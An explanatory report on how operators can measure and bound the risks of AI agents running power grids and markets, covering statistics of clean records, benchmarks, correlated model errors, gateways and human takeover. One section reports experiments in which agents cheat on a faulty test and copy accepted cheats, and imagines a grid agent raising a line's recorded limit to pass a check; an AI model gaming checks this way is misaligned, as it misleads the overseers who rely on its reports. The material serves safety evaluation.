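Waymo's record on injuries is strong. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The exact method Waymo uses to calculate 95% confidence intervals for counts of rare events gives a range of 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles for 3 crashes. Even the top of that range is far below the human rate of 0.21.

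The results for single cities are less certain. For crashes involving a serious injury or death, the next table uses the rule of three, or its equivalent for one or two crashes.

| Area | Waymo's distance (million miles) | Waymo's crashes | Upper bound on Waymo's rate (per million miles) | Human rate (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
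| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists its Atlanta crash rate as 100% below the human rate because it has had none of the crashes being counted there so far. Human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, so Waymo's zero could easily be luck. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is higher than the human rate, so the Atlanta record alone can't show that Waymo is safer there.

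Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven far enough in its areas to detect a significant difference. The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven little, and none of its cities gets much snow.

Waymo combines all its software releases in these figures because each release has too few miles to analyze separately. The figures give a sound estimate of the service's average effect, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today. Waymo uses separate checks before each release to decide whether that version is ready.

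A grid operator will find this record hard to match. Waymo gathers evidence from many cars at once, whereas the hypothetical operator has one agent on one grid. Several operators could pool their records if they used the same agent, but their networks and data would differ. Crash counts also measure harm reasonably well, because one car crash rarely causes another across town. The agent's mistakes can cause failures elsewhere on the grid, so counting them is a much poorer measure of the harm it could do.

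### Rare disasters and clean records

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often harm is likely to occur, but not on how severe it could be. Because blackout sizes have a heavy tail, events missing from a short record may account for much of the risk.

Suppose each act by the agent saves €1,000, but one act in a million causes a blackout that costs €2 billion. Blackouts then cost an average of €2,000 per act, so the operator loses an average of €1,000 per act. But if the agent acts 30,000 times in two years, there is a 97% chance that it causes no blackout and the managers see only the €30 million in savings.

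An agent without a flaw that could cause a blackout would always have a clean record. An agent with the flaw is almost as likely to have one, so a clean record hardly helps to tell them apart. Showing that the blackout rate is below one in a million would take 3 million actions without a blackout, or 205 years at about 40 actions a day.

Averages can hide the risk of rare catastrophes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures of an agent's reliability into one score but leaves safety out, because an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% could otherwise score well overall.

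### Benchmark success and repeated runs

Since a field record takes so long to build, a vendor may offer benchmark results instead. If an agent has a 90% chance of success in each run, independently of the others, its chance of ten successes in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Developers call the chance that all k attempts succeed pass^k. They also use pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is almost 100% for the same agent over ten attempts. An operator whose agent acts on a live grid needs pass^k, while pass@k suits a programmer who can try ten solutions and keep the best one.

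An agent could also average 90% by always solving nine tasks in ten and never solving the tenth. That would be much easier to manage, because the operator could find the tenth task and leave it to dispatchers. Real agents show both patterns. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent using GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

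Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, on one benchmark of general assistant work and another of airline customer service. Accuracy rose a good deal over the period, but reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Dispatchers could check the grid agent for this by describing the same overload to it in several wordings.

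Recent models did break fewer rules and judge their chances of success more accurately. Newer models have come out since, and neither benchmark resembles a control room. Five runs are also too few to detect rare failures, since five successes out of five are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. Still, the study supports asking for repeated runs, and its conclusion about autonomy seems right. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

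METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, publishes a popular measure called the *time horizon*. This is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model succeeds at it half the time. METR (2026) estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, mostly on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. The estimate means that the model would probably fail about half of the tasks that take a skilled person almost five hours. A manager could easily misread it as meaning that the model can work alone for that long.

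Newer models' time horizons are harder to estimate. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

METR also reports horizons at 80% success, but not at 99%. It explains that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, as the rule of three implies (3/300 is 1%). The share of tasks that contain errors would also have to be far below 1%. Benchmarks often have a higher share of faulty tasks than that. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one of their benchmarks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

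METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, which is plausible, but a growth rate isn't enough to work out how long those horizons are today. An operator also can't safely extend METR's fitted curve from 50% to 99.99%, because the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so results on hard tasks affect its estimate for easy ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Lengthening a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

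### Testing more often where failure is likely

An operator can learn faster by running more tests in the conditions most likely to cause trouble. If maintenance days make up 2% of the year, a random sample of 10,000 simulated actions contains only about 200 from those days. Testers can instead draw half of the sample from maintenance days.

The raw failure rate from such a test overstates the real rate because maintenance days are over-represented. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each result by how common its conditions are in reality, divided by how common they are in the test. A failure on a maintenance day gets a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. If the agent fails 20 times in 10,000 tests, always on maintenance days, the estimated real failure rate is 20 × 0.04/10,000, or 1 in 12,500. With random sampling, 10,000 tests would have a 45% chance of finding no failures.

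The correction requires knowing how common each condition is. If maintenance days are 4% of the year, the true rate is twice the estimate. The other half of the sample, 5,000 clean tests on ordinary days, gives an upper bound of only about 1 in 1,700 on the error rate for those days, so the operator still needs many more ordinary tests to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that developers of driverless cars already use importance sampling to encounter dangerous situations more often. They add that such methods typically need detailed data or a validated simulator. A grid simulator may be least accurate in the conditions that testers want to oversample, and weighting the results cannot correct for dangers that the testers did not think to include.

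### Starting from what an assessor already believes

Bayesian statistics can combine a clean record with other evidence. The assessor begins with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. The prior hardly matters when there are many failures in the record, but it can determine the result when there are few or none. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that unsupported assumptions about the prior risk "dangerously unsound reasoning".

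Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After t years without a failure, the chance of another s years without one is then t/(t + s), so two clean years give only a 50% chance of two more. An assessor who started with more optimistic assumptions would get a much higher figure from the same record.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* reduces the assessor's freedom to choose a prior. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% sure that the agent does harm at most once in 100,000 acts". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

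For a clean record, the worst prior is easy to find. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let b be the higher rate that the operator wants to rule out. The worst prior places all of θ exactly at ε, the highest rate the belief allows. It places the rest just above b, because an agent there is only slightly too dangerous and so the most likely of the bad ones to have a clean record. After n clean acts, the confidence that the rate is at most b is

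θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The table shows how many clean acts are needed for this to reach 95% when b is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000. The starting beliefs are illustrative.

| Initial confidence (θ) | Clean acts needed | Time at 40 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 | 2.2 years |
| 70% | 23,300 | 1.6 years |
| 90% | 8,300 | 7 months |

An assessor who starts 90% sure needs about a quarter as many acts as the rule of three requires, while one who starts at 50% gets no reduction. The method therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify the 90%. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to keep a role in such claims, because some uncertainty always remains. But experts have hardly any experience of language-model agents acting on power grids,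 so 90% would be hard to defend from past cases alone.

Poor records can undermine even a cautious calculation. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor in a driverless car that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by intervening needlessly and two by missing a danger. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor has to guess how many were of each kind, and Salako and Muhammad show that a cautious guess can still produce a dangerously optimistic claim. The grid agent can also act when it shouldn't or fail to act when it should, so its log has to distinguish the two kinds of error.

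The same paper describes two extensions that would suit an agent whose model keeps changing. The first applies evidence from an old version to a new one, if the assessor has grounds to believe that the change was an improvement. The second, *confidence bootstrapping*, starts with a small deployment and uses its error-free record to support a claim about a limited period ahead. With the equal-odds prior above, two error-free years give a 96% chance that the next month will be error-free, but only a 50% chance that the next two years will be.

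### Limits that hold whatever the agent does

The operator can also reduce how much it has to prove about the agent by using a gateway to block dangerous requests. Suppose a blackout can occur only if the agent makes a dangerous request and the gateway fails to block it. If the agent makes such a request at most once in 1,000 acts, and the gateway lets through at most one in 1,000 of those requests, then a dangerous request gets through at most once in a million acts.

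Showing a failure rate of at most one in a million by watching the whole system would take 205 years, but each half of the claim needs only 3,000 trials without a failure. The agent completes 3,000 actions in 75 days, and engineers can send the gateway 3,000 dangerous requests in an afternoon. With 95% confidence in each half, the operator can be at least 90% confident in both.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the gateway is no worse at stopping the agent's faulty requests than other faulty requests. Butler and Finelli refused to accept this kind of assumption for separately written programs. If the agent and the gateway read the same maintenance record, one outdated limit can make both fail, and the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

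A fixed limit on the size of an action avoids the multiplication. A gateway can block any generator change above 50 MW regardless of what the agent was trying to do or whether the maintenance records are current. The code for that check can be short enough for engineers to prove that it never passes a larger change. The proof holds only if the code in service is the code they checked and every command goes through it. They also have to show, with the wrong-action test, that the grid can withstand a mistaken 50 MW change in every state the envelope allows.

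The clean record only has to support a much weaker claim if a mistake can do only minor harm and a dispatcher can undo it in time. The operator might then accept one mistake in 100 actions. That takes 300 actions without a mistake, or about eight days at 40 a day, though the operator should spread them over several seasons so they don't all come from one week of mild weather.

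## Checking for errors that several AI systems make together

An agent that passes every test on its own can still cause trouble when several operators install it. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that five neighbouring operators each run a copy of the agent, and that each has shown its own grid can withstand one mistaken generator change of 50 MW. All five copies use the same weather service. When the service wrongly forecasts a drop in wind power in the north, each copy raises output in the south by 50 MW within minutes. Together, these changes send an extra 250 MW along a line between the regions that has only 200 MW of spare capacity. The line is overloaded even though every copy stayed inside its operating envelope, and it could have carried four of the five changes.

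Shared data caused this failure, but a fault in the shared model could have caused it too. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts fail at once for the same reason. Systems that share no data or model can also fail together, because one system's action changes the conditions that another reacts to. AI agents that see one another's work may also copy one another's bad habits.

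### How shared failures add up

A standard engineering formula shows how much common causes matter. Let p be the chance that each of two systems fails on a given case, and β (beta) the share of each system's failures that also hit the other. The chance that both fail is then

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

where βp covers the shared failures and the squared part covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p at 1% and β at 10%, this comes to 0.1% plus 0.008%, or about 0.11%. Two independent systems would fail together only 0.01% of the time, so sharing a tenth of their failures makes a joint failure eleven times as likely.

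| Systems | Failure rate of each | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures if 10% are shared | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 930 | 11 times |
| Three | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| Two | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 9,900 | 100 times |

Adding a third system hardly helps, because the shared causes make it fail too. Making each system ten times more reliable cuts joint failures only to about a tenth, whereas it would cut them to a hundredth if the systems were independent. The last row also applies to the agent and its gateway. If they share 10% of their failures, a dangerous request gets through about once in 10,000 acts, rather than the once in a million expected if they failed independently.

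### How often language models make the same mistake

Nobody has the failure records needed to estimate β for AI agents on power grids. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how often language models give the same wrong answer on exams. If two models each picked at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question, they would match a third of the time.

In some tests, real models make the same error far more often than that. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

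Buying AI systems from different vendors may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between the models. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so shared errors may matter more as models improve.

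These figures mostly measure how alike the wrong answers are once models have failed, so they are not values of β, and a grid agent has many more ways to be wrong than an exam candidate. An operator can get closer to β with a measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Two models answer the same questions several times, and each answer from one model is paired with each answer from the other to the same question. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, the score is the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer.

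Suppose the agent and an AI checker each get 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong. They are both wrong on 20 cases, and on 15 of those they make the same mistake. At least one of them is wrong on 80 cases, so the score is 15/80, or 19%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only two or three cases. Twenty joint failures correspond to a β of nearly 0.4.

The formula also shows why a checker that fails more often can be the better choice. If an agent fails 1% of the time, pairing it with a conventional program that fails independently 3% of the time gives a joint failure rate of 0.03%. Pairing it with a second AI system that also fails 1% of the time, with a β of 10%, gives 0.11%.

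### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Programs can also fail together by reacting to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, according to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), excerpted by TraderPlanet.

According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the crash began when an investor set out to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts to protect shares it already held. The investor's program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

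High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They avoid holding much for long, so they soon began selling, largely to one another. The SEC and CFTC found that in one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program counted all these trades as volume. If trading rose from a hypothetical 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000 because the same contracts kept changing hands, a program set to sell 9% of volume would go from selling 900 a minute to 3,600, although no new buyers had arrived. The slide in futures ended after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

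Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied transaction records from the same futures market for that day and the three days before. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that their trading pattern did not change when prices collapsed. The traders had not started the crash, but they would not hold enough contracts to absorb such a large sale. A reviewer watching any one of their programs that afternoon would have seen it working normally.

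People still argue about what triggered the flash crash. Many reports named Waddell & Reed as the seller, but the firm said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, and US prosecutors said his orders that day had contributed to the crash. Whoever started it, the feedback between volume and selling came from the trading programs interacting, and none of them was AI in the modern sense.

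### What financial authorities have observed, and what they fear

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found little empirical evidence so far of AI systems moving markets together. But its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) also says that nobody has a direct measure of how AI models interact in markets. Fewer than half of the authorities that answered the FSB's survey collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often, so an effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

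The FSB cites one working paper, which found that trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices were all associated with ChatGPT outages. Enough investors may have been relying on the service for its outages to affect the market.

In Britain, the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, trading and investment. Firms thought it too unpredictable to be worth the risk. The committee saw similar strategies amplify price moves that month, as hedge funds cut their borrowing after war broke out in the Middle East. It did not attribute this to AI.

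By November the committee was more worried. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents as evidence of how hard it is to control AI agents, alone or in groups. It adds that common technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected. These are observations about AI agents and suppliers, but a resulting market crash is still a forecast.

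Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June that agents could amplify volatility if they all responded in the same way to similar prompts (*Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, The Business Times, 2026). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, added that trading agents might collude or leave markets short of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Human traders quoted that month in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) did not expect such agents soon. The officials' fear still seems reasonable, since much simpler programs produced this kind of feedback in 2010.

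### The bullwhip effect and the Beer Game

In supply chains, small changes in what customers buy often become large swings in what factories make. This is the *bullwhip effect*, and analysts measure it by dividing the variance of orders by the variance of demand. Suppose customers alternate between buying 90 and 110 units a week, while the shop alternates between ordering 80 and 120. The variances are 100 and 400, so the bullwhip ratio is 4. If each of four firms in a chain doubled the variance it received, the ratio for the whole chain would be 16.

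The Beer Game reproduces this in a classroom. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Deliveries typically take two weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and players pay for both unsold stock and unfilled orders. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents. They ran each version of the game 30 times, for 25 simulated weeks each time, and compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 students in 12 classes at Georgia Tech.

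Without any special training, agents using the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower than the student teams did, and agents using GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower. An earlier generation of models had run up about twice the students' costs. But results varied widely between identical games.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
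| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

Based on the percentages, an average student team had costs of roughly 5,900 to 6,900, so the worst GPT-5 mini game cost more than a typical human one.

Long and colleagues then held customer demand at exactly four units a week, so any variation in orders between runs had to come from the agents. Orders still varied, and the variation grew from the retailer to the factory and from week to week. The usual bullwhip ratio divides by the variance of demand, which was zero here, so they instead divided the run-to-run variance of each firm's orders by that of the firm it supplies. A ratio above 1 means the chain is amplifying its agents' inconsistency.

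Asking the model for each order 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, because the samples tended to repeat the same errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and failing to count stock already on its way. A simple spending cap worked much better. For Qwen-3 4B, it cut the average cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45%, and reduced the variation from 26% to 12%.

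Training helped only when the agents shared one model that learned from the experience of all four firms. This brought the average cost down to 952 and the highest to 1,353. Four separate models, each trained only on its own firm's costs, did worse than the untrained model. Sharing a model carries a risk of common-cause failure, but its copies can learn to coordinate. Rival companies that each tune an agent to their own costs will not get that benefit.

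*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found a bullwhip effect among language-model agents, which, like people, didn't plan far enough ahead. Their decisions were steadier than those of human players, and sharing information made the supply chain work better. In Long and colleagues' experiments, providing current customer demand lowered costs for every model, but adding five weeks of history and an analysis made the more advanced models do worse than with current demand alone.

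### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents that can read one another's work may pick up behavior as well as information. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could accept the failure, or stop and report the fault.

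When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Catching cheating only partly stopped it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

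Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% after three rounds where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

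The percentages won't transfer to a control room, because every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and agents at rival grid operators would rarely see one another's work. But the same situation could easily arise inside one company. When no permitted action will clear an overload, the invented agent must stop and call a dispatcher, just as Vaid's agents were supposed to report a test they could not honestly pass. If the agent sees in the shift log that another agent cleared its overload by raising the line's recorded limit, and that a checking program accepted the plan, it has an example to copy. The operator can plant such an entry in a simulated log and count how many agents copy it. It can also keep plans out of the shared log until they pass a separate check against the operator's own limits.

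### Testing the agent in company

To set a baseline for a group test, engineers simulate a shock that affects the whole region, such as a wrong wind forecast followed by the loss of a power station, with dispatchers responding as usual and the existing automatic equipment running. They repeat the simulation many times and calculate the propagation rate, λ. Then they run the same shocks with the agent in control of its permitted actions and different systems operating alongside it. The results below are illustrative.

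| Who acts in the simulated region | λ | Average total failures for each initial one, 1/(1 − λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers and existing automation | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| One agent and existing automation | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| One agent, other firms' agents and existing automation | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Five copies of the agent and existing automation | 0.50 | 2.0 |

A single agent looks harmless here, but five copies raise λ far more than a mixture of agents does, which suggests that the cause is the model or the data the copies share. The operators could give the copies different forecasts, or have each wait a random few minutes so that it can see the measured effect of the others' changes before acting. They could also cap the total change the five copies may make at once, at 200 MW in the shared-line example. If λ had risen as soon as one agent joined the existing automation, engineers would instead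 look for actions that set off relays or automatic voltage controls.

For a supply chain, the shock could be a sudden doubling of demand, and the bullwhip ratio replaces λ. Testers should report the worst run as well as the average, since games that cost more than twice as much were not visible in Long and colleagues' averages. They should also repeat the test with AI controlling 10%, 50% and all of the network, because an agent that stabilises a system when it controls a small share may destabilise it when it controls a large one.

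A simulator can reveal a rise in λ within days, while outage records would take years to show it, but for this test the simulator also has to cover the neighbouring regions.

### What no single operator can see

An operator can't run most of this test. It can copy its own agent, but it may not know which models its neighbours use or when they change them, and a trading firm will not lend its programs to a rival. A good result goes out of date when more companies buy the same product. An operator also has little reason to pay for the test, since others would bear most of the harm. The Bank of England's committee raised the same concern about firms that deploy agents in payments and markets.

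Much current guidance does not address errors that several AI systems make together. In June 2026 the FSB (2026) consulted on 12 sound practices for using AI, which each financial institution would apply within its own organisation. Even if every firm in a market followed all 12, they could still all sell at once.

A body with a wider view, perhaps the reliability coordinator on a grid or the exchange or central bank in a market, could do more. It could start with a register of which models and data each firm uses and how much each system may do alone. The FSB suggests counting the institutions that rely on each widely used model. A register would have revealed the five copies in the example, but it would miss models that make the same mistakes without any known connection, so the body also needs to test how the systems behave. Firms could submit their agents in sealed form to a shared simulator,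 where the body could run them together without showing anyone a competitor's software.

The Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank are jointly studying whether AI agents herd, and are considering safeguards that would limit or halt trading across a whole market, according to *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞). Britain already has a regime for supervising suppliers that many financial firms depend on. In April the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that its powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A minister said the government expected to name the first suppliers this year.

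A regulator could also make each approval depend on how many it has already given. The coordinator might let agents built on one model control up to 200 MW of generator changes across the region, and require a new group test before anyone adds more. The fifth operator to install the agent would then have to show that the grid can withstand all five copies making the same mistake.

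## Checking that people and fallback systems can take over

Even an agent that does well in these tests will sometimes fail or meet a situation outside its operating envelope, and a dispatcher will have to take over. The envelope's timing rule assumes that a takeover takes 10 minutes. Even if that is accurate when the operator grants the agent authority, takeovers may take longer two years later, because dispatchers get less practice the better the agent works.

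### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. The operator therefore mostly watches, and steps in only when something has gone wrong and the job takes more skill than usual.

Watching a process doesn't maintain the skill of controlling it. Bainbridge argues that after a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator who used to adjust the process in a few smooth moves may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as a novice does. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Someone who hasn't been in control also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form that picture,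 but a dispatcher taking over from the agent has only a few minutes.

When almost nothing happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour, so an alarm is needed to detect problems. Making staff keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later workers would never get that experience. The invented operator has the same problem. Its current dispatchers will probably do well in their first drills, but their results won't apply to people hired after the agent took over.

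### What studies of skill loss have found

Bainbridge's paper doesn't measure how fast skills fade. Some recent studies do, but they come from medicine and online experiments, not from control rooms.

In colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. Before their clinics introduced the software, the doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. The study covered only the three months before and after the change and wasn't randomised, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

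Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used the software and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors found more while using it, but were no better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the analysis adjusted for differences between patients. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

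Liu, Christian and colleagues tested what happens when AI help is withdrawn without warning, in randomised experiments with 1,222 people (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the first experiment, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with a chatbot, then had to do three more without it. They solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the chatbot solved 74% and skipped 11%. The method of excluding weak participants may have exaggerated the gap. In a second experiment that corrected for this, the chatbot group solved 71% and the other group 77%, with no significant difference in skipping. People who had asked the chatbot for answers did worst, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these two groups may have differed in other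 ways.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nothing depended on the answers, so these experiments may show a loss of effort more than a loss of skill, and a dispatcher with an overloaded line has every reason to try. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's performance with AI systematically overestimated how they did afterwards without it. Good results in the control room while the agent is running are therefore poor evidence of how the dispatchers would manage alone, so the operator has to time them with the agent switched off.

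### Timing a takeover

The operator can time each of the four steps in a takeover separately: dispatchers notice the failure, understand the state of the grid, decide what to do, and act. The envelope leaves a dispatcher at least 12 of line A's 20 minutes to correct a mistake. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Dispatcher in practice (minutes) | Dispatcher out of practice (minutes) | In practice, but no alarm sounds (minutes) |
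|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Understand the state of the grid | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Decide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Act | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10** | **13** | **24** |
| **Within 12 minutes?** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

The takeover would fail if diagnosis took three minutes longer. Practice can shorten the diagnosis but not the last step, which depends on how quickly the power stations respond. A clear display of the agent's latest actions would also help, provided it comes from the gateway. Bainbridge warned that operators who are used to computer displays may struggle if they lose those displays in an emergency.

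Takeover time has to be measured from the moment of failure. If the operator measured it from when somebody noticed the failure, the last column would show 9 minutes and the takeover would appear to pass.

### Silent failure in the 2003 blackout

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled. The control system still collected valid measurements, but no more alarms sounded or appeared in the log, and the operators took the silence to mean the grid was fine. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the software.

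In that time FirstEnergy lost three major lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, each after contact with an overgrown tree. A neighbouring utility had phoned at 14:32 to report that a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected, and it phoned again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator relied on the broken alarm system to dismiss this correct information, replying that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem.

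When the main server failed, its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures sent automatic pages to the IT staff, who restarted the main server. Its diagnostics showed every program running, but the alarms were still frozen, and nobody checked with the control room.

The first of the three lines failed 51 minutes after the alarms did. If the operators had been warned that the alarms had stopped, they could have used that time to start checking their screens by hand. This might not have prevented the blackout, but they would have known that the absence of alarms didn't mean the grid was running normally. Twenty years earlier, Bainbridge had asked who would notice if an alarm system failed, and suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary.

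The invented agent therefore passes this test only if something that doesn't depend on the AI can detect its loss. The gateway could do this from a separate computer with its own power supply and data connection. It would expect a message from the agent every 30 seconds and sound an alarm if one failed to arrive. A regular message shows only that the program is running, as FirstEnergy's diagnostics did, so the gateway should also send the agent a practice problem every few minutes and check the answer. Practice problems need a channel with no route to the power stations, because test messages in the format of real ones once helped cause a false missile warning.

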